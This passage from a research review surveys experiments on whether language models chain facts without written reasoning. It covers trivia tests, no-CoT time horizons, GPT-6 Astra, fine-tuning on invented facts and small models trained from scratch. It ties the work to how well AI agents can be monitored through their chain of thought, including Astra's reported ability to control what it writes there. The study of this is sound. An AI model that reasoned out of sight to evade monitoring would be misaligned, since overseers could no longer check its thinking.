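Precautions against hidden reasoning can also lower scores. Greenblatt marked Gemini's answer wrong whenever it returned reasoning, which happened much more often with some amounts of filler or repetition than with others. Gemini's rise from 46% to 60% could therefore partly reflect fewer rejected responses. The gain for Opus 4 is better evidence because experimenters can switch off its reasoning and begin its reply with "Answer:".

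Worked examples in the prompt (few-shot examples) raise similar problems. Greenblatt always gave Gemini 20 of them because they made it less likely to reason before answering. They can also help a model understand the task. With no worked examples, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% at adding two facts when the question appeared once and 84.7% when it appeared five times. Testing only the first prompt would have underestimated the model. Filler can also cause failures. Baherwani and colleagues found that lists of animals or colors cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score to near zero, as the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long replies.

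Leaked questions are a growing risk because Greenblatt published the code that generates the dataset, and developers of later models may have trained on its output. One sign of a leak is that a model does as well on hard questions as on easy ones. Greenblatt found this on several well-known sets of competition mathematics problems, where Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% without CoT regardless of difficulty. The steep fall in accuracy from two hops to four suggests that the models in the 2026 study had not memorized the multi-hop questions. Anyone using the dataset on newer models would need to repeat that check or write new questions.

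### Measuring task length instead of hops

Multi-hop trivia covers only a small part of what a model might do without written reasoning. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding, knowledge and safety-related questions. They used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from writing out their reasoning before they answered.

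Their main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They fitted a curve of the form

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b log t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs. The horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%. A model that succeeds on 80% of one-minute tasks and 20% of nine-minute tasks, for example, has a horizon of three minutes, because the curve uses the logarithm of time. Some of the human times came from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. As a second measure of difficulty, the researchers used the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question in eight attempts.

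Without chain of thought (CoT), GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The time horizon without CoT had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Horizons on software tasks with CoT had doubled about every 182 days. The trend without CoT stayed much the same when the researchers left out any one model or used only questions with measured human times, although restricting the questions widened the interval to 166–1,883 days. The estimates for long tasks are weaker because only one of the short-answer benchmarks in the main analysis had tasks that typically take people more than half an hour.

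These results show that models are getting better at answering hard questions immediately, but they don't show how many facts a model can chain. A three-minute task might require one long calculation, several independent lookups or a single obscure fact. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks measure some factual recall as well as reasoning. They also didn't rule out stored answers question by question, as tests of latent composition try to do. A multi-hop question may take someone who knows the facts less than two minutes and still be hard for a model.

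### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did far better than this trend, which predicted a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) used the same tasks and estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15–40 minutes, with a plausible range of eight minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved most of the tasks. It improved most clearly on tasks that require steps in sequence, including a test of chained lookups.

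Subramani suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems and wrote 24 new prompts to check. Astra did at least as well as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on every one. The most informative prompts are four versions of one question, each starting further from the answer than the last. In the shortest, the model has to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. The others replace "Belgrade" with a description.

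| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| As the capital farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

This design shows where a model begins to fail, because the last steps are the same in every version. But the test repeats one question, and its answer is easier to guess than those in Greenblatt's dataset. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that picked at random among the matching elements would be right about one time in seven. Astra's 20% on the longest version is therefore weak evidence that it completed the whole chain.

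Astra could also have answered without using the geography, since few capitals have airports named after inventors. But its score fell from 100% to 70% when the question described Belgrade instead of naming it, a change that should have made little difference if Astra had relied only on the airport clue. Deleting the reference to the river would test this more directly. Subramani estimated that Astra could manage four or five hops when some of the facts were fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

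Astra's design may help explain the improvement. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) discusses reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", running the same layers more than once before producing a token. A model built this way could retrieve the bridge in a high layer on its first pass and use it in a lower layer on its second. Subramani considered this a plausible explanation for Astra's results.

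OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has played down the change in design. He said the computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A related measure is opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of computations that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a chain-of-thought token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* uses it as a proxy for how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without writing it down. Even a less than twofold increase in depth could matter for two-hop questions, because one more pass through the layers that store facts may be enough to reach the second fact.

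According to the same article, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, thinks that repeated layers don't explain why Astra writes less reasoning than earlier models. Raschka thinks stronger models make fewer mistakes and so need less text. In the system card for Astra, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and better able to control what it writes in its CoT. Neither source settles whether the repeated layers help Astra chain facts. Astra and Sol may also differ in size and training data, so a fair test would compare models trained on the same text, with and without repeated layers.

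## Fine-tuning models on invented facts

Outsiders can't prove that a combination of real facts was absent from a commercial model's training data, however odd the combination seems. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tune a trained model, which means training it a little further on a small set of texts. These texts teach it that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Then the experimenters ask the model where Russ's spouse was born.

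The model can't have learned this answer in pretraining, because the link between the names is new. Even if "Russ" and "Showing" happen to appear on the same page somewhere, that coincidence can't raise a score over hundreds of such questions. The experimenter also writes all the text that links the names, and so doesn't need to search billions of documents for it. The remaining risks are that the model learns a direct link from Russ to Showing during fine-tuning, or that it guesses from the list of possible cities.

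### Teaching the model two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 chains of this kind, each with a person, a spouse and the spouse's birth city. For each chain, they wrote a question about each single fact and two versions of the two-hop question, one answered with CoT and one answered immediately. They paraphrased every question and answer 30 times, so that the model would learn the facts rather than particular sentences.

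| Chains | Single facts | Two-hop questions with CoT | Two-hop questions without CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 demonstrated | Training | Training | Training |
| 243 undemonstrated | Training | Test | Test |

This gave (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples. The demonstrated chains showed the model how to answer two-hop questions immediately. For the undemonstrated chains, it saw only the two single facts in separate documents and had to combine them itself.

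The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and answered the new two-hop questions well with CoT. GPT-4o did worse with CoT than GPT-4o mini, possibly because of a problem with OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Without CoT, all four models scored no better than chance. If the 243 answers were all different, chance would be about 0.4%.

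The models could use the same facts when they wrote out the steps, so missing knowledge can't explain this failure. Badly formatted answers can't explain it for Llama and Qwen either, because the researchers restricted these two models to valid answers. When the researchers removed all the two-hop examples from Llama's training, or only those with CoT, its scores with CoT fell, while its scores without CoT stayed at chance.

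### The shuffled-answer baseline

Accuracy can miss partial learning, because it counts only the model's first choice. A model might consider Showing five times as likely as a typical wrong city and still rank some other city first. Balesni and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which is lower when the model gives the right answer a higher probability. For N questions,

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(aᵢ given qᵢ),

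where qᵢ is a question and aᵢ its correct answer. To find out what loss a model would have without composing anything, they shuffled the answers among the test questions and calculated the loss again:

shuffled loss = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ log p(a′ᵢ given qᵢ),

where a′ᵢ is the answer that question i received in the shuffle.

Suppose the model has learned that the answers are cities and that some cities are more likely than others, but it ignores whose spouse the question is about. It then gives any particular city the same probability in every question. The two sums contain the same terms in a different order, so a relation-answer shortcut can't make the two losses differ. If the model consistently gives the right city a probability of 2% and a typical wrong one 0.4%, the loss on the right answers is lower by ln(2 ÷ 0.4) = ln 5, or about 1.6. This would be clear evidence of learning even if accuracy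 were zero.

For Llama and Qwen, the loss on the right answers stayed almost identical to the shuffled loss throughout training, so the right cities had not become noticeably more probable than the shuffled ones. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for the two OpenAI models because they couldn't measure the probability of a chosen answer.

A difference in loss alone would not have proved composition. The baseline controls for guesses that ignore the subject, but a direct association between Russ and Showing would also lower the loss on the right answers.

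### Two attempts to make composition easier

One possible cause of the failure is that fine-tuning stored the facts in the wrong order, with the second fact in lower layers than the first. If this were the only cause, accuracy should have been around 50%, because facts stored at random layers would be in the right order about half the time.

Balesni and colleagues tested the idea anyway by teaching Llama the first fact of each chain while changing only layers 0–12, and the second while changing only layers 12–24. They then trained all the layers on the two-hop examples, and ran the whole sequence twice. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance, and accuracy did not improve. Training in stages also made the model worse at the single facts and at answering with CoT.

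In their other attempt, they trained the model to identify the bridge by adding a second loss at layer 10, at the point where the model has just read the description of the bridge, such as "Russ's spouse". One version rewarded an internal state from which the model could predict the word "Hay". The other rewarded a state similar to the model's input vector for "Hay". Llama learned to do this for the training questions, but this didn't carry over to the test questions, and its accuracy without CoT did not rise. Neither version rewarded the model for using the bridge to look up the second fact.

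### Teaching both facts in one document

Llama did better when each training document contained both facts of a chain, as in "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." It then answered some two-hop questions correctly without CoT. It also did so when the prompt contained the facts.

This success is weaker evidence of composition than it seems. When the model learns to predict "Showing" at the end of the document, the preceding text includes "Russ", so training can link "Russ" directly to "Showing". Balesni and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason for the improvement. The model would then have a stored answer that it learned during the experiment instead of before it.

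They also tested documents with other text between the two facts. Sentences about the couple's heights and hobbies made little difference. Mixing in the facts of three other chains lowered accuracy, but it stayed above chance. With ten other chains, accuracy fell to chance, although the loss stayed below the shuffled baseline.

A model could also get these results by association. A document with three extra chains contains four couples and four cities. A model that remembers which cities were in Russ's document, but not which one belongs to Hay, can guess one of the four and be right 25% of the time. A reader raised this objection in the online discussion of the paper, and Balesni and colleagues agreed that success with both facts in one document probably doesn't count as true reasoning.

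The reader then repeated the experiment with three extra chains and, in one run, got an accuracy of about 25%, compared with about 5% in the paper. The reader took this as a sign of composition, but a model that only remembered the document's four cities and guessed among them would also score 25%. The reader also proposed a better test, which is to look at the wrong answers. If the model names Showing much more often than each of the other three cities, it has learned more than which cities were in the document.

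### Joining an invented fact to a real one

The clearest positive results come from semi-synthetic chains, which join one invented fact to one real fact. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this design in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They fine-tuned OLMo 7B on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then asked it what language people speak in John Doe's city. The model had already learned the real fact, that people in Tokyo speak Japanese.

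They also tested the invented fact as the second step of the reasoning. After fine-tuning the model on the claim that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, they asked for the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The model had to use a fact learned before fine-tuning to get from the temple to Tokyo, and then apply the invented fact to name the mayor.

To score an answer, the researchers ranked all the answers in the test set by the probability the model gave each one. A rank of 0 means the model gave the right answer the highest probability. They then repeated the training with some layers frozen, so that fine-tuning could store the new facts only in the other layers.

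| Frozen layers | Average rank, invented fact first | Average rank, invented fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could combine a new fact with an old one whether the new fact came first or second in the chain. Freezing some of the layers didn't affect its perfect recall of the new fact by itself, but it determined where in a chain the model could use that fact. A test of single facts would have missed this difference. The model also composed facts only at certain values of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. An experimenter who chose another rate might have concluded that the model couldn't compose facts.

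Feng and colleagues used only a few kinds of fact, all with a city as the bridge. Balesni and colleagues extended the design to 17 sets of about 20 invented facts each, linking fictional people to real things such as programming languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on one set at a time and then tested it with questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, after training the model on the fact that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, they asked who created her favorite language (Martin Odersky). They used 63 types of question in all.

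Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without CoT, and its loss fell well below the shuffled baseline. If it had composed every pair of facts it knew, it would have scored about 0.99 × 0.65 = 64%, so its actual score was a little under a third of the maximum expected from its recall. In the online discussion, Balesni and colleagues called latent two-hop reasoning unreliable because of this average. But Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports much higher scores on real facts for some newer models.

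Semi-synthetic chains are the strongest behavioral evidence of latent composition because no text connects the subject to the answer. Pretraining text doesn't mention Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, and the fine-tuning text doesn't mention Martin Odersky, so Scala is the only known link between them. The training also included no two-hop examples.

A model can still guess the answer, and more easily here than with invented cities. If many of the 20 languages share a paradigm, such as object-oriented programming, a model can often name the right paradigm without knowing anyone's favorite language. The simplest baseline is the model's score before it learns any of the invented facts. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, measured this on 1,380 questions from 18 sets in the same benchmark. Llama-3-8B scored 8% before fine-tuning and 17% after, so about half of its final score could come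 from guessing. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9% before and 11% after, or 9% and 10% under stricter scoring that rejects any response naming the bridge.

Even the score before fine-tuning may be too low a baseline, because training on the 20 facts also teaches the model which languages are likely to come up. The model could then get some answers right by naming the creator of one of those languages for any person in the set. The shuffled-answer loss controls for such guesses, because they don't depend on which person the question is about. For Llama, the improvement in loss is therefore better evidence than the 20% accuracy. An experimenter could also check for guessing by asking the fine-tuned model about fictional people who weren't in its training data.

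### From "The Two-Hop Curse" to a warning about failures

The first version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, November 2024), didn't include the semi-synthetic chains and reached a very different conclusion, that language models lack a general ability to compose facts latently. The title alludes to the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A".

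That version suggested that the failure might be a fundamental limitation of language models. Such a limitation would have made agents easier to monitor through their written reasoning. The researchers also tested nine models on real facts. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 0% without chain-of-thought reasoning on around half the question categories. They took this as further support for the idea of a limitation, and speculated that models succeeded on the other categories because the facts had appeared together in pretraining.

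The revised version of 2025 still reports that models fail to combine two invented facts, but it no longer treats this as a general limit. The semi-synthetic result contradicts such a limit, since a model that couldn't compose facts at all would have failed on every one of those chains. One of the "lessons" in the new title is that an artificial experiment can produce a spurious failure. The paper now uses the test on real facts only as background, because stored answers could have affected the scores.

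The original experiment tested only one pair of relations, spouse and birth city, and taught both facts in the same artificial way, which was a narrow basis for a general claim. In the first version, fine-tuned models succeeded without CoT only when both facts appeared in the same training document, where the models could have learned a direct link. The experiment had no control task on which the models could combine separately learned facts, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were unable to compose facts or whether fine-tuning had left these particular facts in an unusable form.

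### Why two invented facts might not combine

One objection is that a short round of fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining. Balesni and colleagues reply that the 30 paraphrases taught the models the facts themselves, as the results with CoT indicate, and that the reversal curse occurs with both kinds of training. But models can't always use the facts they can state to make further inferences. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, found that how easily a simple classifier could read a relation from a model's internal states was a better predictor than recall of whether the model could extend that relation to new cases.

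A difference in storage can't be the whole explanation, because the semi-synthetic chains also contain a fine-tuned fact. Feng and colleagues show that a fine-tuned fact can be either the first or the second step.

The two designs differ both in the number of invented facts and in whether the bridge is real. In the chain from Russ to Showing, the bridge is an invented person, whereas Scala and Tokyo are real and appear many times in the model's pretraining data. The failure could come from either difference. An experimenter could separate them by teaching a model two invented facts that share a real bridge, such as someone's favorite programming language and an invented mascot for that language.

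In another experiment, Feng and colleagues assigned an animal to each of a set of real cities and invented two verbs, so that if John Doe "dax" Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. After training on examples of both statements, the model could learn which city a new person "dax" and usually give the correct animal. It did much worse if it was trained on all the animal statements before any of the city statements. The researchers suggest that a model learns to use stored facts when it is trained on consequences of facts it has already learned, and that if the consequences come first, it can only memorize them.

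One experiment tested whether a model had learned a reusable step from city to animal or a list of people and their animals. Researchers took the change in weights from learning the animal statements and added it to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals that matched the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13, compared with 8.38 in a control. Most of what the model had learned was therefore the reusable step. This shows that two invented relations can combine when they are linked by a real city that the model has already used as a link in training.

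Hay had no such history. Each bridge in the fully invented chains appeared in only two single facts, plus one two-hop question if the chain was demonstrated. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given the models too little reason to learn composition instead of memorizing the demonstrated answers. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* gives a related reason to expect failure. It measured how much information small models can store, and its results suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to compose it latently, but only once to use it with CoT. In the online discussion, one of the researchers added that, with invented data, each fact also had to appear in some other two-hop question, in the same position, which the facts in the undemonstrated chains never did.

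Another reader suggested that a model may not form a proper concept of something that appears in only two of its training facts. The reader later trained small models on sets of linked items, such as a country, a color, a number and an animal. Pythia 70M, a very small open model, could match six items after training on 12 of the 30 possible links between them. Gemma 3 1B failed with a fine-tuning method that takes less compute. These experiments were informal and had no full write-up, but they suggest testing the idea by teaching the model many facts about Hay before asking about Russ's spouse.

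Balesni and colleagues propose a more specific cause. The model learns to produce Hay as an output from "Russ is married to Hay" and to use Hay as an input from "Hay was born in Showing". To answer a two-hop question without CoT, it must use the output of the first step as the input to the second, but its internal representations of Hay in these two roles may not match. In models trained from scratch, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* likewise links successful composition to consistent representations of the bridge entity, the one that connects the two facts.

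### How fine-tuning represents the bridge

Shi tested this explanation in November 2026 using real entities as bridges. In one example, ordinary fine-tuning taught a model that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. When asked for the official language of her country, the model answered "Latvia". It had learned to say the new word but didn't use it to look up the language. Depending on the model and training method, between 25% and 56% of the errors on such questions were of this kind.

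Shi's method, called LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss that changes how the model represents the description of the bridge:

reading loss = |h − e|² ÷ |e|².

Here h is the model's internal state after it reads a description such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". The target e is the original model's state, at the same layer, after it reads "Latvia" in the sentence "This is about Latvia". Training therefore makes the description give later layers much the same input as the country's name would. Another term keeps the model's states for descriptions of other people's countries unchanged. LEGIBLE doesn't train on any two-hop questions.

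Shi compared the methods on 213 questions in which the invented fact comes first and the real one second. The first column of scores shows how often the original model answered the same questions with the true facts, such as Lipnitskaya's actual country.

| Model | Original model, true facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54% | 30% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 30% | 62% |
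| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 30% | 63% |

After LEGIBLE, the models combined the new facts more often than they had combined their original ones. The scoring is generous because it accepts an answer anywhere in a short response to either of two wordings of the question. A stricter score rejects responses that name the bridge or the old answer and requires the right answer in the first clause. This lowers all the figures, to 45–53% for LEGIBLE, 11–21% for ordinary fine-tuning and 30–37% for the original models. The models trained with LEGIBLE did about as well on the three quarters of questions whose description of the bridge was not in the training text, so they hadn't merely learned particular phrases.

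It also improved results on the semi-synthetic benchmark from Balesni and colleagues. For their two ways of supervising the bridge, the table gives the best-scoring version.

| Training method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17% | 11% |
| Earlier bridge supervision | 22% | 20% |
| LEGIBLE | 49% | 41% |
| Question names the real entity | 67% | 66% |

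The last row is a practical upper limit because it requires only the second fact. In this comparison, LEGIBLE and the earlier supervision acted on the same layer and position, so the difference in their results came from what they trained the bridge to resemble. This suggests the earlier supervision may have failed because it had the wrong target.

Shi tested more directly whether the target matters, using the 213 questions. With everything else unchanged, training the description to resemble an unrelated entity gave scores of 15–23%. Training it towards the vector that makes the model say "Latvia" gave 22–23%, below the score from ordinary fine-tuning. Replacing only the bridge's internal state in already fine-tuned models also helped. In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on one wording of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%, with no further training. The models could evidently still take the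 second step but lacked a usable bridge.

Across 18 variants of the training on Qwen2.5, accuracy correlated at 0.95 with how consistently the bridge resembled the new entity rather than the old one. Several of the variants are the same method with a different setting, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it would be from 18 distinct methods.

Fine-tuning can also make it harder for a model to combine a fact it already knew with other facts. Shi retaught Qwen2.5 facts it could already state, then tested whether it could combine each one with a second fact that wasn't in the training. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 57% after ordinary fine-tuning but rose to 89% after LEGIBLE. Since neither fact was new to the model, this is good evidence that fine-tuning itself causes spurious failures.

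Shi didn't test chains in which the bridge is invented too, such as the one from Russ through Hay to Showing, even though he promises in the paper's subtitle to lift the two-hop curse. LEGIBLE copies the original model's representation of a known entity, and a model that has never encountered Hay has none to copy.

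## Training small models from scratch with combinations held out

A fine-tuned model keeps what it learned in pretraining, which the experimenter did not choose and cannot fully inspect. Some researchers therefore train small models from scratch on an invented world. They generate its entities and facts at random, so they know every fact in the training data, every pair of facts it combines and every pair of names that appears together. The randomness also prevents a model from inferring an answer from a surname or doing well by guessing a popular answer. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and most of them learn from strings of symbols that only loosely resemble language.

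### Four kinds of held-out question

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built a world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 randomly chosen facts linking it to other entities, for a total of 40,000 single-hop facts. They divided these into composed facts (95%) and never-composed facts (5%). They trained a model on every fact individually, and also on two-hop questions that combined only the composed facts.

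Wang and colleagues tested new combinations of two composed facts and combinations of two never-composed facts. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, added the two mixed cases. They label a composed fact I ("in-distribution") and a never-composed fact O ("out-of-distribution"), and put the letter for the first hop first.

Suppose a model learns six facts about a man called Bram:

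| Single fact | Group |
|---|---|
| Ana's mentor is Bram | Composed |
| Cleo's boss is Bram | Composed |
| Bram plays the cello | Composed |
| Bram lives in Lima | Composed |
| Dov's neighbor is Bram | Never composed |
| Bram studied law | Never composed |

It also trains on two two-hop questions: which instrument Ana's mentor plays (the cello) and where Cleo's boss lives (Lima). The experimenter can then ask four kinds of held-out question:

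| Type | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| II | Where does Ana's mentor live? | Lima |
| OI | Where does Dov's neighbor live? | Lima |
| IO | What did Ana's mentor study? | Law |
| OO | What did Dov's neighbor study? | Law |

The model has learned both facts behind each question, but no training example links Ana or Dov to Lima or to law. A model that has only stored answers fails all four questions, and one that can combine any two facts it knows passes all four. In this toy world a model could guess Lima because it is the only city, but in the real experiment any of 2,000 entities could be the answer. The full-size world also has trained questions about what other people's mentors studied, so Bram and the relation "studied" both appear in trained combinations, but the fact that Bram studied law does not.

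### Models can reuse a second hop they have practiced

Wang and colleagues' main model had eight layers and the same design as GPT-2. After about 14,000 training steps, it got more than 99% of its training examples right but no more than 9.2% of new II questions. An experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that it could only memorize. With about 50 times as much training, its II accuracy approached 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On OO questions, the model showed no progress even after 2 million steps. Larger models learned to answer II questions in fewer steps but still failed on OO questions.

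The delay depended on how many two-hop questions the training data contained for each composed fact. At 18 questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% on II questions before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the number of questions per fact fixed did not have a similar effect.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes a similar experiment with all four types of question. An eight-layer model was trained on 38,000 composed facts, 2,000 never-composed facts and 273,600 two-hop questions, roughly 38% of the possible combinations of composed facts. It eventually answered every II question and more than 80% of OI questions correctly. Its accuracy on IO and OO questions stayed near zero through 3.5 million steps, although it had learned all the single facts.

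These results are good evidence that a model can compose facts by reusing a trained second hop with new subjects, but not that it can combine any two facts it knows. The model can't have stored the answer to an II or OI question, since no training example linked the subject to the answer. In the toy example, it has to get from Dov to Bram before it can reach Lima. But it can take the second step only with a fact that was used as a second step in training.

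Ye and colleagues tested this limit by removing every training question that used certain composed facts as the second hop, while keeping questions that used them as the first. The model then failed II questions that needed those facts as the second hop, but its other answers were unaffected. A fact must therefore have appeared in the right position, not just in some combination. Facts that appeared more often as second hops also became usable sooner.

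Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the order of the layers. The lower layers find Bram and the upper layers find where he lives, so the model needs a copy of "Bram lives in Lima" in its upper layers. Training favors storing that copy only if the fact appears as a second hop. Comparison questions, such as which of two people is older, support this explanation. A model can look up both ages at once in the same layers, and Wang and colleagues found that it could compare people whose ages had never appeared in a trained comparison. Greenblatt found a similar difference in commercial models, which were much better at adding two facts than at chaining them.

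The success on OI questions depends on the training data. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, it appeared when 80% of the facts were composed but not when 50% or 30% were. It also disappeared when they removed the composed facts from the single-fact training. They call the success "illusory" and attribute it to the format of the questions. A single-hop question about Dov's neighbor begins with the same symbols as a two-hop question about Dov. Because the model processes text from left to right, its internal state after those symbols is the same in both. Learning the single fact therefore also prepares the model for the first hop.

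"Illusory" seems too strong, since the model still has to find Bram and use him. But if the explanation is right, the OI result might not carry over to ordinary English, which often puts the second relation first, as in "the home city of Dov's neighbor". The two questions would then not share a beginning.

### An experiment with 100,000 invented people

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026) uses the same design with English text instead of symbols. Its 100,000 invented people each have six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers split the people into two groups of 50,000, with each person's friend and enemy in the same group as that person. They trained every model on short biographies of everyone, and most models also on extra texts that combined facts about only the first group, the exposed people.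 They then fine-tuned each model on two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed people and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the second group, the held-out people.

| Extra pretraining text | Exposed: single facts | Exposed: two hops | Held-out: single facts | Held-out: two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| Best of nine mixtures | 99% | 76% | 82% | 1% |

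The 97% on single facts and the 76% on two hops come from different models. In the model with the best two-hop score, knowledge of the held-out people fell to 82%, probably because the extra texts meant it trained less on their biographies. Missing facts can't explain the failure, because every model still scored zero on held-out people when the researchers counted only questions whose two single facts the model had answered correctly.

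The 76% for exposed people is much weaker evidence of composition than it seems, because some of the extra text directly stated answers to two-hop questions, in sentences such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." The researchers kept the test questions out of fine-tuning, but they don't report keeping the same combinations out of pretraining. The amount of text suggests that pretraining included all of them. The exposed people have 800,000 two-hop combinations, and the English sentences of this kind added about 70 million tokens of unique text. This is about 87 tokens per combination, enough to state each one several times.

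A model could therefore treat "friend's birthplace" as one more fact about Marcus and recall it in a single step. Several other results fit this explanation:

- Texts that also named the friend, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", barely helped when used without the other kind. A model can predict Ashford from Delia Crane's name in such a sentence, so it has little reason to link Marcus to Ashford.
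- Every model scored 1–2% on three-hop questions, whose answers no training text stated.
- In a breakdown by attribute, the model with the 76% score could name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time. If it had to identify the friend before answering, its two-hop score should not have been much above 60%.

The last point needs some caution because the 60% is hard to reconcile with the same model's overall score of 99% on single facts, and because a model might identify a friend internally without being able to produce the exact name. Still, these results together make stored answers the more likely explanation for much of the 76%. To test composition among exposed people, the researchers could remove a random share of the combinations from the pretraining text and score the models only on those.

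### Whether a model must have seen a fact in a combination

The researchers conclude that exposure to combined facts in pretraining is necessary for latent composition. Their experiment supports this for the very small models they trained. They tested the nine mixtures only on models with about 124 million parameters. They also tried larger models, up to 774 million parameters, but only without the extra texts.

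They argue that size wouldn't matter, because more parameters can't make up for a missing training signal, and because Press and colleagues found a compositionality gap in models with up to 175 billion parameters. But those models got some two-hop questions right rather than failing nearly all of them, and the gap has narrowed in newer model families. Large models may still need exposure during training, since natural text may provide plenty of it through phrases such as "the capital of her home country".

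*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) provides better evidence against the general claim. Venuto and Venuto kept Wang and colleagues' eight-layer model and changed only the training data. A two-hop question in this format has three symbols: the subject, the first relation and the second relation. The model works out the bridge at the second symbol. Venuto and Venuto therefore added a second copy of each individual fact, without combining any facts, and put a meaningless placeholder in front, as in "[placeholder] Bram home". This puts Bram's name in the position where the model would otherwise have to work out the bridge.

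In a world of 200 entities, the model went on to answer all the OO questions correctly, after a long delay. Without the extra examples it stayed near zero. The researchers then removed parts of the training data to see which were necessary:

| Change to the training data | Result on OO questions |
|---|---|
| Extra examples for never-composed facts only | Failure |
| Extra examples for all composed facts but only some never-composed facts | Partial success |
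| No two-hop questions | Failure, on II questions as well |

A model apparently has to learn from examples how to combine facts, but it can then combine facts it has never seen in any combination, provided it has learned them in a suitable position. But in Wang and colleagues' full-size world of 2,000 entities, accuracy rose more slowly and had not reached 100% when training ended. When only some of the never-composed facts had extra examples, the model failed altogether.

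Changing the model can have a similar effect. A looped model repeats its layers, so a fact stored in one place is available for both hops. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between the lower and upper halves of their model let it answer OO questions, though it learned these much more slowly than II questions. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looped models reached up to 97% on IO questions and 84% on OO questions. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports the same contrast between looped and standard models. Its looped models could also answer questions with more hops than any in training if they ran more loops, although too many loops made them worse. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model, so limits found in standard small models may not apply to it.

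In the fine-tuning experiments by Feng and colleagues, a larger standard model, OLMo 7B, could also use an invented fact as a second hop, although no text had used it that way. Seeing a fact in combinations therefore seems necessary for small standard models trained on ordinary examples, but there is little reason to think all language models need it.

### Training on answers or on every token

Many of these experiments differ from ordinary language-model training in what they reward. Wang and colleagues trained their model to predict only the answer, whereas language models train on every token:

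answer-only loss = −log p(answer given question)

next-token loss = −(1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(token given all earlier tokens),

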